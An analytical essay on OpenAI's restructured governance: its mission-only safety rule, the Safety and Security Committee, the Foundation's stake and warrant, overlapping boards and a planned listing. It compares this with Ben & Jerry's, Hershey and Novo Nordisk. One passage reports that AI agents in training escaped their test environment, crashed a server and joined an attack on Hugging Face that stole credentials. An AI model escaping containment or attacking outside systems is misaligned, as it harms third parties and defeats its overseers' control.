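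On "safety and security issues", OpenAI Group's certificate says directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must usually balance it against other interests. This is the strongest protection in the settlement, and stronger than anything in the default PBC rules.

The rule's reach depends on what counts as a safety issue. A decision to release a model that might help someone build a weapon clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a decision to move computers from safety testing to a popular product, or to lobby against a safety law, does. Not for Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. Its September 2026 update noted that OpenAI had still not published its interpretation of the phrase (Not for Private Gain, 2026).

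The rule also limits the reasons directors may use rather than the decisions they may make. Directors may not delay or release a model to please stockholders, but they could release it because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead, or because the revenue will pay for safer models later. Both reasons concern the mission and also favor the profitable choice. An attorney general would have difficulty proving that they were not the real reasons.

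The wording of the mission is also disputed. The published version is now "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which does not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, told Fortune that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI prioritizes profits over safe products. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the settlement, also criticizes OpenAI for dropping its explicit references to safety.

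The legal effect is probably smaller than they suggest. The two states required OpenAI Group to adopt the mission stated in the nonprofit's certificate, which the Delaware Department of Justice describes as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter, which promises to help a safer competitor. Not for Private Gain argues that this promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate.

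### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, not OpenAI Group's. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation and OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security.

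The committee can block the release of one model without intervening in the rest of the company. In 2023, a board that disliked a release could only order the company to stop and hope that it obeyed, or dismiss the chief executive. The committee's power may be easier to use because staff are much less likely to threaten to resign over a six-week delay than over Altman's dismissal.

The exact limits of the committee's authority are unclear, however. Its approval right has to match its practice before the restructuring, and part of its authority comes from a board resolution of 15 September 2024. Two years later, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish both the resolution and the contract. The Foundation's board could also reduce the committee's authority. It must notify California's attorney general before any material change, but it does not need his agreement.

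Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives everything their members regularly receive, along with any other safety information that goes to the board. This is a real improvement on the access OpenAI's earlier board had when it learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. But managers still decide much of what the directors receive, so if the directors don't hear about an incident, he may not hear about it either.

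The Foundation has the right to build its own expertise. OpenAI Group must provide, free of charge, the staff, models, research and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the board could ask for twenty safety engineers to work for the committee, for example. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any dedicated oversight staff.

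### What the states learn

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a reduction of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but he cannot veto it. If he objects and OpenAI goes ahead, he would have to sue, and he could have as little as three weeks to prepare a case against a very large company.

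Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior managers of OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law alone would not require. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers.

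Not for Private Gain argues the states may supervise OpenAI more actively than before, even though the nonprofit they regulate now does less. It is much easier for an official to check whether a report appeared or a director resigned from one of the boards than whether a charity's directors have neglected humanity's interests. The agreement also has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone.

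### A cap or a share

The Foundation received ordinary shares worth about $130 billion in exchange for its old claim on profits above the investors' caps. It also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will get significant additional equity if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI has not disclosed the formula.

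A tenfold rise in 15 years requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. If the number of shares stayed the same, OpenAI Group would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040, up from $500 billion at the closing. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, about $167 billion in total (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026)).

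Whether the exchange was a good one depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The table gives a rough comparison. Press reports in 2023 put the nonprofit's ordinary stake at about 2%, so the table assumes that it would have received 2% of all payouts until the investors reached their caps, and everything after that. Testimony in Musk's case put the caps at more than $250 billion in total. That total would have grown, because Microsoft's cap rose each year and new investors would have wanted caps too, so the table also shows a total of $1 trillion. It leaves out the warrant and any dilution. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

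| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share, caps of $250 billion | Nonprofit's share, caps of $1 trillion | Foundation's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| 250 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| 500 | 255 | 10 | 130 |
| 1,250 | 1,005 | 270 | 325 |
| 5,000 | 4,755 | 4,020 | 1,300 |

On these assumptions, ordinary stock is better for the Foundation until total payouts reach about 1.3 times the caps ($331 billion in one case and $1.32 trillion in the other). Above that point the old claim is better, and the difference soon becomes very large, which the warrant could not make up for. If payouts reached $10 trillion, the old claim would have been worth at least $9 trillion, so the Foundation would need about 90% of the company to match it.

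The old claim was also worth more if OpenAI's future was very uncertain. Suppose OpenAI has a one in ten chance of paying out $5 trillion and otherwise pays nothing. The average payout is $500 billion, as in the table's third row, and 26% of that is still $130 billion. But the old claim would be worth an average of $476 billion with the lower caps and $402 billion with the higher ones.

OpenAI would answer that investors would not have paid for the computers under the old terms, so the comparison is unrealistic. That is plausible, and it favours ordinary stock in all the modest outcomes. In the largest one, though, the Foundation would gain only if the restructuring raised total payouts from $5 trillion to at least $15 trillion. Timing is a better argument for the exchange, because money for preparing society for AGI would be much less useful once AGI exists. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit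 everyone*, stressed that the nonprofit now has access to major resources "before AGI arrives".

The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), described the Foundation as the country's largest charity, but it has so far spent very little of its wealth. It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly 0.025% of its holdings at the end of that year, partly because it had owned the new shares for only two months. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", without a timetable, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. If it were a private foundation, it would have to spend about 5% of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion. But its wealth is almost all stock in a single unlisted company, which is harder to spend than cash.

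This wealth gives the Foundation a financial interest in the company it supervises. If a long safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $8 billion, some 200 times what it gave away in 2025. Under the mission-only rule, directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's. But the Foundation spends its money on the mission, so a director might sincerely count the loss of billions for medical research as a harm to humanity.

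Not for Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant in particular rewards speed where the public might need caution. This seems overstated if OpenAI's description is accurate, because the payoff depends on the share price when the warrant expires in 2040, not on how soon the price reaches that level. A disaster in 2030 would reduce the warrant's value more than a delay would. The ordinary shares probably create the stronger incentive to hurry, because the Foundation may want to sell them much earlier.

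### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's board has eleven members. Nine of them (Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince) are also the directors of OpenAI Group, and Taylor chairs both boards. The other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend OpenAI Group's meetings as observers without a vote. To replace a director of OpenAI Group, they would need at least four votes from its current directors.

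Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI defends this overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and it does give the directors first-hand information about the company, which the old nonprofit board badly lacked. But it also means that those nine are judging their own conduct when the Foundation's board considers whether OpenAI Group's directors have neglected the mission.

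Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met the states' requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. Under California's agreement, a "current" director was to leave OpenAI Group's board, but OpenAI recruited someone new instead. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this was enough. Appointing Christiano was also a stronger choice than moving an existing director. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. He works on evaluating models for the US government, but will now stay out of all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI there. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he has also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

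The Foundation's board chooses its own members, so neither investors nor the public selected the current directors. All of them except Altman and D'Angelo joined under the settlement that brought Altman back, or later. This doesn't make them Altman's friends, but it means that boards formed after the failed dismissal chose the people who would have to attempt another one. The directors still have the legal power to do so, which is why Fried and Reiter think the risk of a repeat remains.

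Most of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, which means they don't work for it and have no interest that could compromise their judgement. OpenAI Group's board decides who meets this test. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists possible conflicts of interest. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman own stock in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the settlement. Vélez and Vince, both finance executives, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Altman, whom nobody counts as independent, has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A congressional committee is investigating his dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into them.

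A business tie to OpenAI might not affect a director's vote on most matters. It would be more troubling in a close decision about delaying a product, because a customer or supplier linked to the director could lose money from the delay even if the director owned no OpenAI stock. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the independence rule, which seems fair given how little OpenAI has published about its reasoning.

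The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. It has recruited Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health research, to run its life sciences programme. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its AI resilience work, which might have to fund research critical of OpenAI's own models. When asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor testified that OpenAI Group "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". A charity can oversee research without doing any itself, but it needs someone who can judge whether the company's answers are right.

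### How the committee has used its power

The committee has delayed models. At the trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, found no details of when or why this happened, so the requests may date from before October 2025 and are evidence of the committee's influence more than of its new contractual rights. A company can agree to a short delay for many reasons. Whether the committee can overrule management would become clear only if management refused a request or a delay was very expensive.

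In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training escaped their isolated test environment and began exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and it disclosed the attack on 21 July.

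The models involved had not been released, so the power to halt releases could not have helped. The committee's authority over model development and its right to approve safety decisions might have helped, depending on what the unpublished documents say and whether anyone told its members. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

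OpenAI also slowed down its own work. In August it announced new safeguards and temporarily paused some training and testing, after finding that a model called Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI says in an essay, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI presents this as the company's decision. It is good evidence that managers will sometimes accept a delay, but not that the committee forced them to.

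The public has been able to follow governments' actions more easily than the committee's. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The regulators can require answers, but outsiders can learn what the committee did only if OpenAI publishes something or one of its directors testifies.

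### Does the law now protect profit from the mission?

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI has used the PBC form backwards. In the abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, posted on LexBlog, he explains that Delaware designed the form for ordinary companies that wanted to add a public purpose and whose directors needed protection from stockholders who might sue them for giving up profit. OpenAI started with a mission and adopted the form to make room for profit, so the law now protects directors who move away from the mission.

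Suppose OpenAI Group can charge schools in poor countries either a low price or a high one that earns more but excludes many of them. Under the 2019 structure, investors had agreed that the mission came first, so a director who preferred the high price would have had to justify it as serving humanity. A director of OpenAI Group can now weigh the schools' interests against the stockholders' and favor the stockholders, and the PBC statute protects that decision if it is informed, disinterested and not absurd.

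Goldblatt adds that Delaware's rules on damages protect directors in the decisions that a mission-controlled company most needs to police. Because the mission is so broad, he says, a court has no benchmark for judging the balance directors struck. He thinks the formal checks respond to the wrong events and do little about government demands, an executive who acts alone, or steady commercial pressure that never comes up for a formal decision.

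The argument is convincing for ordinary business decisions but weaker for safety decisions, where the certificate doesn't let directors balance competing interests. The Foundation's directors also remain directors of a charity. They can rely on the PBC statute when they set a price as OpenAI Group's board, but not when they decide, as the Foundation's board, whether to keep Group directors who have ignored the mission. In practice, only the attorneys general are likely to enforce their duties as charity directors.

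Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, uses the same distinction to defend the settlement, which she said "requires primacy for safety and security" while letting OpenAI remain a leading innovator. Taylor claims more broadly that commercial success and the mission advance together because the Foundation gets richer as the company grows. This is true of the Foundation's grants, but it doesn't help when the profitable choice is the harmful one, which is the only kind of decision for which the Foundation needs control. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre, views the corporate form itself more favourably. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it provides "a clear and durable vehicle" for goals beyond stockholders' gains.

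Goldblatt tests his theory on a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in February 2026. By his account, Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which has the more elaborate corporate structure, did not visibly resist. He concludes that the leaders' convictions mattered more than the structure. But the two companies differed in other ways that one comparison can't rule out as causes, and OpenAI's directors may have seen no conflict with the mission. The case does show that a right to appoint directors has little effect on a decision the directors don't contest.

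He still thinks a structure like OpenAI's is useful because it can expose failures, give them consequences and give outsiders a chance to respond. That would be a reasonable defence of the settlement if OpenAI published more. Publishing the committee's contract, its 2024 resolution and the warrant's formula would be a good start.

### The planned stock market listing

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. The Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to the German overview *Die größten Börsengänge 2027*, but the company has not set a date.

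OpenAI is also struggling to raise money. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) describes a private funding round that began in September with a target of $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December the target had fallen to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and investors had committed about $11 billion. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter, including stock-based pay, was about $13.5 billion.

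The prospect of a listing is already affecting the company's priorities. According to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), Brockman told staff in early December that going public would bring more scrutiny of OpenAI's business figures, and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. An instruction like this could easily reduce long-term safety research without anyone making a decision the committee would recognise as a safety issue. It is an example of the commercial pressure Goldblatt has in mind.

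A public listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's approval to weaken the Class N stock or to let new shares vote on directors, and the Foundation would have to notify California before agreeing to reduce its own rights. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the stock and the committee's contract will both survive a listing. A prospectus should clarify some of these points, since new investors will want to know who can dismiss the board and how many shares the warrant might create.

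A public market would also make it much easier for the Foundation to sell shares to pay for its programmes. But every share it sells reduces its power to block the removal of directors. If its share of the votes fell from 26% to 10%, a removal would need 74% of the other votes, instead of about 90%. The Foundation would still appoint the replacements, but investors could remove up to a third of the board every year until it chose people they preferred.

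A listing would also bring in the lower threshold for suing a listed PBC, so stockholders would need only $2 million of shares to sue, instead of about $25 billion at the valuation OpenAI is seeking. Most stockholders who can afford a lawsuit will care mainly about the share price. But a wealthy donor or a large campaign group could buy $2 million of stock and become the first outsider, apart from the attorneys general, with a clear right to ask a court whether OpenAI Group's directors had considered the mission at all.

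## Ben and Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk as comparisons

Before OpenAI, one other company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, had let directors overrule investors who could neither choose nor dismiss them. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978. They campaigned on political causes and kept control through a special class of shares after selling stock to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000. To win the deal, it agreed to share power with a board it did not control.

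### The board Unilever agreed to

Under the terms Fried and Reiter describe, the board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one with the chief executive, and independent directors held the rest. The independent directors elected their own chair and successors, and could be removed only if a majority of them requested it. They had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief in the later litigation, quotes a clause that let the board stop the chief executive from launching products, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark.

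Unilever kept control of Ben and Jerry's money and operations. It also appointed the company's chief executive, after consulting the board, and every employee ultimately reported to that person. The independent directors could therefore forbid actions, but they had no staff to carry out a decision that Unilever disliked. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had far more authority in 2023 because they could replace the chief executive themselves.

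Unilever's lawyer Ronald Soiefer stressed that the board was permanent. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said. The board and Unilever kept their arguments private for two decades, although the directors sometimes thought about suing. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and that it resisted cheaper ingredients.

### The Israeli licence

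The businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. His territory included Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in the settlements. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018 and ran the Oakland Institute, a think tank, took up the issue. In July 2020 the board told management to plan a withdrawal from the settlements. But Israeli law does not let a company refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger kept selling there. Fried and Reiter conclude that Ben & Jerry's could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel altogether.

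On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced on its website that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, but would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The board had decided not to renew the licence, but the chief executive added the promise to stay against the board's wishes. The board complained to NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

Fried and Reiter write that the board went ahead with the boycott over Unilever's objections, but the Ben & Jerry's Foundation says in its brief that Unilever supported the decision at first. The State Department and several senators criticised the boycott. In response to it, at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. A group of Unilever's investors also sued, saying the company should have told them about the boycott sooner, but a judge later dismissed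 their case, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to run the business in Israel and the settlements under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees voting against. Unilever replied that the deal had already closed.

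The board and Unilever settled that lawsuit in December 2022, and Zinger kept his rights. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal chose, unless it had a reasonable objection to them. It later agreed to spend another $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or helping them directly.

### Lawsuits, a spin-off and a new board

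The peace lasted less than two years. Mittal chose groups that supported boycotting Israel, and Unilever refused to pay them. In March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024. According to Fortune (2024), it said Unilever had stopped Ben & Jerry's four times from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members. The plaintiffs later added that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump and forced out the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Unilever denied censorship and said Stever had resigned voluntarily.

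In June 2025 Unilever also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year from the company. Unilever said the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight. Greenfield gave up his ceremonial role in September, saying that the independence Unilever had guaranteed was gone.

That December, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9% of the shares, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Ben & Jerry's bylaws now limited independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also told directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)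 reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January 2026, leaving two, both with links to the owners.

Soiefer had said that Unilever could not outlast the independent directors, but a retroactive term limit had almost the same effect. The merger agreement bars the owner from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors ask for it in writing. The former directors say that the term limit amounted to removal. Unilever says it was a lawful use of the governance rules, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

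On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York, P. Kevin Castel, dismissed most of the board's lawsuit. He held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that disputes over payments and the board's governance are going ahead, with Magnum as the main defendant.

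This ruling may matter more to people designing such boards than anything that happened in 2021. The directors had primary responsibility for the mission, but under Castel's reading of the contract, they could not sue on the company's behalf to defend it. Their lawyers had argued that this would leave Unilever to police itself. The OpenAI Foundation is better placed because two attorneys general can sue if someone undermines its charitable purpose.

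Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026) that the company had added the directors improperly (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn*). A company spokesperson said the appointments were about having "the right governance as per the merger agreement". By late October the board had five independent members, and Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a plan to separate the brand from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

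Mittal is also suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. She says they falsely accused her of self-dealing and of diverting money from the charity. Magnum calls her claims unfounded (Stempel, *Le président déchu du conseil d'administration de Ben & Jerry's poursuit Unilever*). On 28 October, a judge in California said he was unlikely to dismiss her claims but was inclined to send the case to New York (Eslinger, 2026, *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY*).

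Ben & Jerry's still campaigns without its old directors. A spokesperson told Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026) about recent stands on immigration enforcement, voting rights and refugees, and about a flavour with the slogan "Fudge Fascism". Cohen says Magnum is destroying the brand. The old board seems to have mattered most for the few causes that the owner found expensive, and a mission board at an AI company would have to matter in the same kind of case.

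### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter use this history to explain "Ben & Jerry's risk", their term for the danger that guardians will harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They call guardians "agents without principals". Unlike directors elected by investors, guardians need not fear losing their board seats over a costly mistake.

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians can give in to commercial pressure, but they think the directors of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI failed by resisting it. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the settlements, and Zinger ended up with permanent rights to sell there. OpenAI's directors dismissed an executive they did not trust in November 2023, but he returned and most of them left. In both cases investors lost money or nearly did. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people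 with money at risk.

They think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring leaves this risk in place, because a self-perpetuating board still controls the company. Directors must ignore profit on safety matters, and since many AI projects raise some safety issue, that rule could cover much of the business. On other matters, the balancing rule for public benefit corporations hardly protects investors, since directors could give profit a weight of only 20%.

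A later court decision supports them on this point. A board selling control of an ordinary Delaware company must normally get stockholders the best price. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery exempted PBC directors from that duty, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). Investors in a PBC therefore can't count on the board to seek the best price even when the company is up for sale.

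Fried and Reiter don't expect OpenAI to have another crisis soon. The new directors presumably got their seats partly because they seemed unlikely to repeat the events of 2023. Competitors have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The directors can also give away more money if the company prospers. But Fried and Reiter think the risk will grow as OpenAI's directors change. Nobody who chose Ben & Jerry's quiet first board in 2000 could have predicted what its successors would do in 2021.

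They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can end the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that guardians under such a threat can push the company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far". The paper admits that this supermajority override also makes it more likely that guardians will do too little. It assumes that investors would hesitate to use it if humanity really were in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government action.

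### What two failures can support

The sample has only two cases, and they went wrong for different reasons. Ben & Jerry's directors shared power with an owner that controlled the staff and the money, whereas OpenAI's directors had full legal control but lost to employees and a supplier. Neither board could make its decisions last. This supports the usual complaint that such boards are too weak at least as well as it supports the fear that they are too powerful.

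The losses at Unilever are also hard to attribute to the boycott. Fried and Reiter say that almost $10 billion of market value disappeared around the time of the announcement, but acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results in the same days. The headline of the article they cite for the fall, of up to 6%, attributes it to rising commodity costs. Gioino gives a much larger figure of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but a longer period includes more other events, such as Unilever's failed attempt in January 2022 to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The headline of the article Fried and Reiter cite on the resignation of Unilever's chief executive mentions that failed bid. Unilever surely spent some money on lawsuits and some management time because of the boycott, but nobody has separated out how much. The pension funds held almost $1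 billion of shares, less than 1% of the company, and any shares they sold went to other investors.

Whether the guardians achieved the opposite of their aim depends on what would have happened without an independent board. Unilever would very probably have kept renewing the licence of Zinger, who had sold the ice cream for more than 30 years, so sales in the settlements would have continued anyway. The board made those sales somewhat more secure, since Zinger no longer needs a renewal. It also won money for Palestinian farmers and charities, some of which remains in dispute. The board failed, but its expensive attempt came closer to changing little than to achieving the opposite of its aim.

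The same applies to OpenAI. Without a nonprofit board, Altman would have remained chief executive. Fried and Reiter suggest that the company may have become less safe because Sutskever and Murati later left, but Murati testified that her concerns were about management, and both might have left under any board. Fried and Reiter also omit a later benefit. The attorneys general could demand a safety committee and a mission-only rule in 2025 because a charity controlled the company, and they could not have done so if OpenAI had always been an ordinary corporation.

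The directors' motives also complicate the argument. Fried and Reiter concede that Ben & Jerry's directors may have acted out of personal politics, and OpenAI's out of dislike for Altman, but reply that the damage was the same. That is true of the harm to investors, but whether the directors defeated their own aim depends on what the aim was. They acknowledge in a footnote that Ben & Jerry's directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding, in which case the directors achieved their aim.

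It is also unclear whether they exceeded their mandate. Fried and Reiter say the company's historical mission was about matters such as sustainability and philanthropy, so a position on Israel did not belong in it. A list of priorities in the governing documents supports their view. However, the articles of incorporation also mention eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities", and according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's brief, the company campaigned on the Gulf War and Cold War spending before Unilever bought it. Unilever accepted a mission broad enough to support either reading, and OpenAI's mission is even broader.

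Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He doesn't name the arbitration or say which side hired him. Much of the paper's account of the boycott also comes from Unilever's court filings, which are as one-sided as the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's brief for the other side. Neither fact affects the contract terms, which are easy to check, but the paper's descriptions of what the directors wanted deserve more caution.

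The override is harder to assess, because nobody has used one. At Ben & Jerry's it would have effectively abolished the arrangement, since Unilever owned all the shares and could have used it at any time. At OpenAI in 2023 it might have let investors and employees with stock restore Altman by a vote instead of a threat to leave, but they would have voted with less information than the directors had. An override protects investors from reckless guardians, but it also lets them overrule guardians who are right. Fried and Reiter hope that investors would leave the guardians alone in a real emergency. This assumes that investors could recognise one, and they might have to do so while the company's managers denied it.

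### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Guardians have a much easier job when their mission depends on the company making money. The chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk each have outside investors and a controlling body whose members choose their own successors, but Fried and Reiter argue that neither example should reassure OpenAI's investors. The Hershey Trust, which has about 80% of the votes, exists to support a school for needy children, and its trustees would breach their duty if they let Hershey's directors sacrifice profits for something else. The Novo Nordisk Foundation must provide a stable basis for the company's business and support medical research and other good causes, which requires steady dividends.

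Even so, the Hershey Trust had a serious conflict in 2002, although not with investors. That July the trustees announced that they wanted to sell the trust's controlling stake and spread the school's money across other investments. They had good financial reasons to sell, because the school depended heavily on the price of one company's stock. But the town of Hershey feared for its jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale and won a temporary order. In September the trustees gave up, although the chewing gum company Wrigley had offered about $12.5 billion.

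In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the legal scholars Klick and Sitkoff found that, after allowing for movements in the wider market, Hershey's stock rose more than 25% on news of the possible sale and fell nearly 12% when the trustees cancelled it. They estimated that blocking the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion. This is much better evidence than the Unilever figures, because the price moved both ways on identifiable news. But buyers nearly always pay extra for control, so the jump doesn't prove that the trust had been running the company badly.

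Hershey's trustees wanted to do what the school's finances seemed to require, but Pennsylvania's elected attorney general stopped them on behalf of people the trust did not exist to serve. An attorney general can protect a charity's mission, but can also add voters' interests to it. California's agreement with OpenAI includes a promise to keep the company's headquarters in the state, which suggests that this happens outside Pennsylvania too.

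The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control in 2025 and met little effective resistance. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, had lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than half from their 2024 peak. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board quickly, while the chair, Helge Lund, and his colleagues wanted a more gradual change. In October, Lund and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. At a stockholders' meeting in November, the foundation used its votes to make Lars Rebien Sørensen chair of the company. Sørensen already chaired the foundation and had once been the company's chief executive.

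The foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77% of the votes, so nobody doubted the result. OpenAI's directors also had the votes they needed in 2023, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted a more successful company, so staff and suppliers had little reason to fight it. Minority investors could object to its method but not to its aim. The case shows that a foundation can replace a board and make the change last, but not that this foundation could have done so in order to give up profitable sales.

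OpenAI may be moving toward this model. Its Foundation now holds a large block of ordinary stock, and its chair has described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. If its directors came to see their job mainly as turning OpenAI's profits into grants, they would have little to fight with investors about. The risk of a conflict like the one at Ben & Jerry's would fall, but only because the Foundation had stopped doing the part of its job that investors might object to.

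### How foundation-owned companies perform

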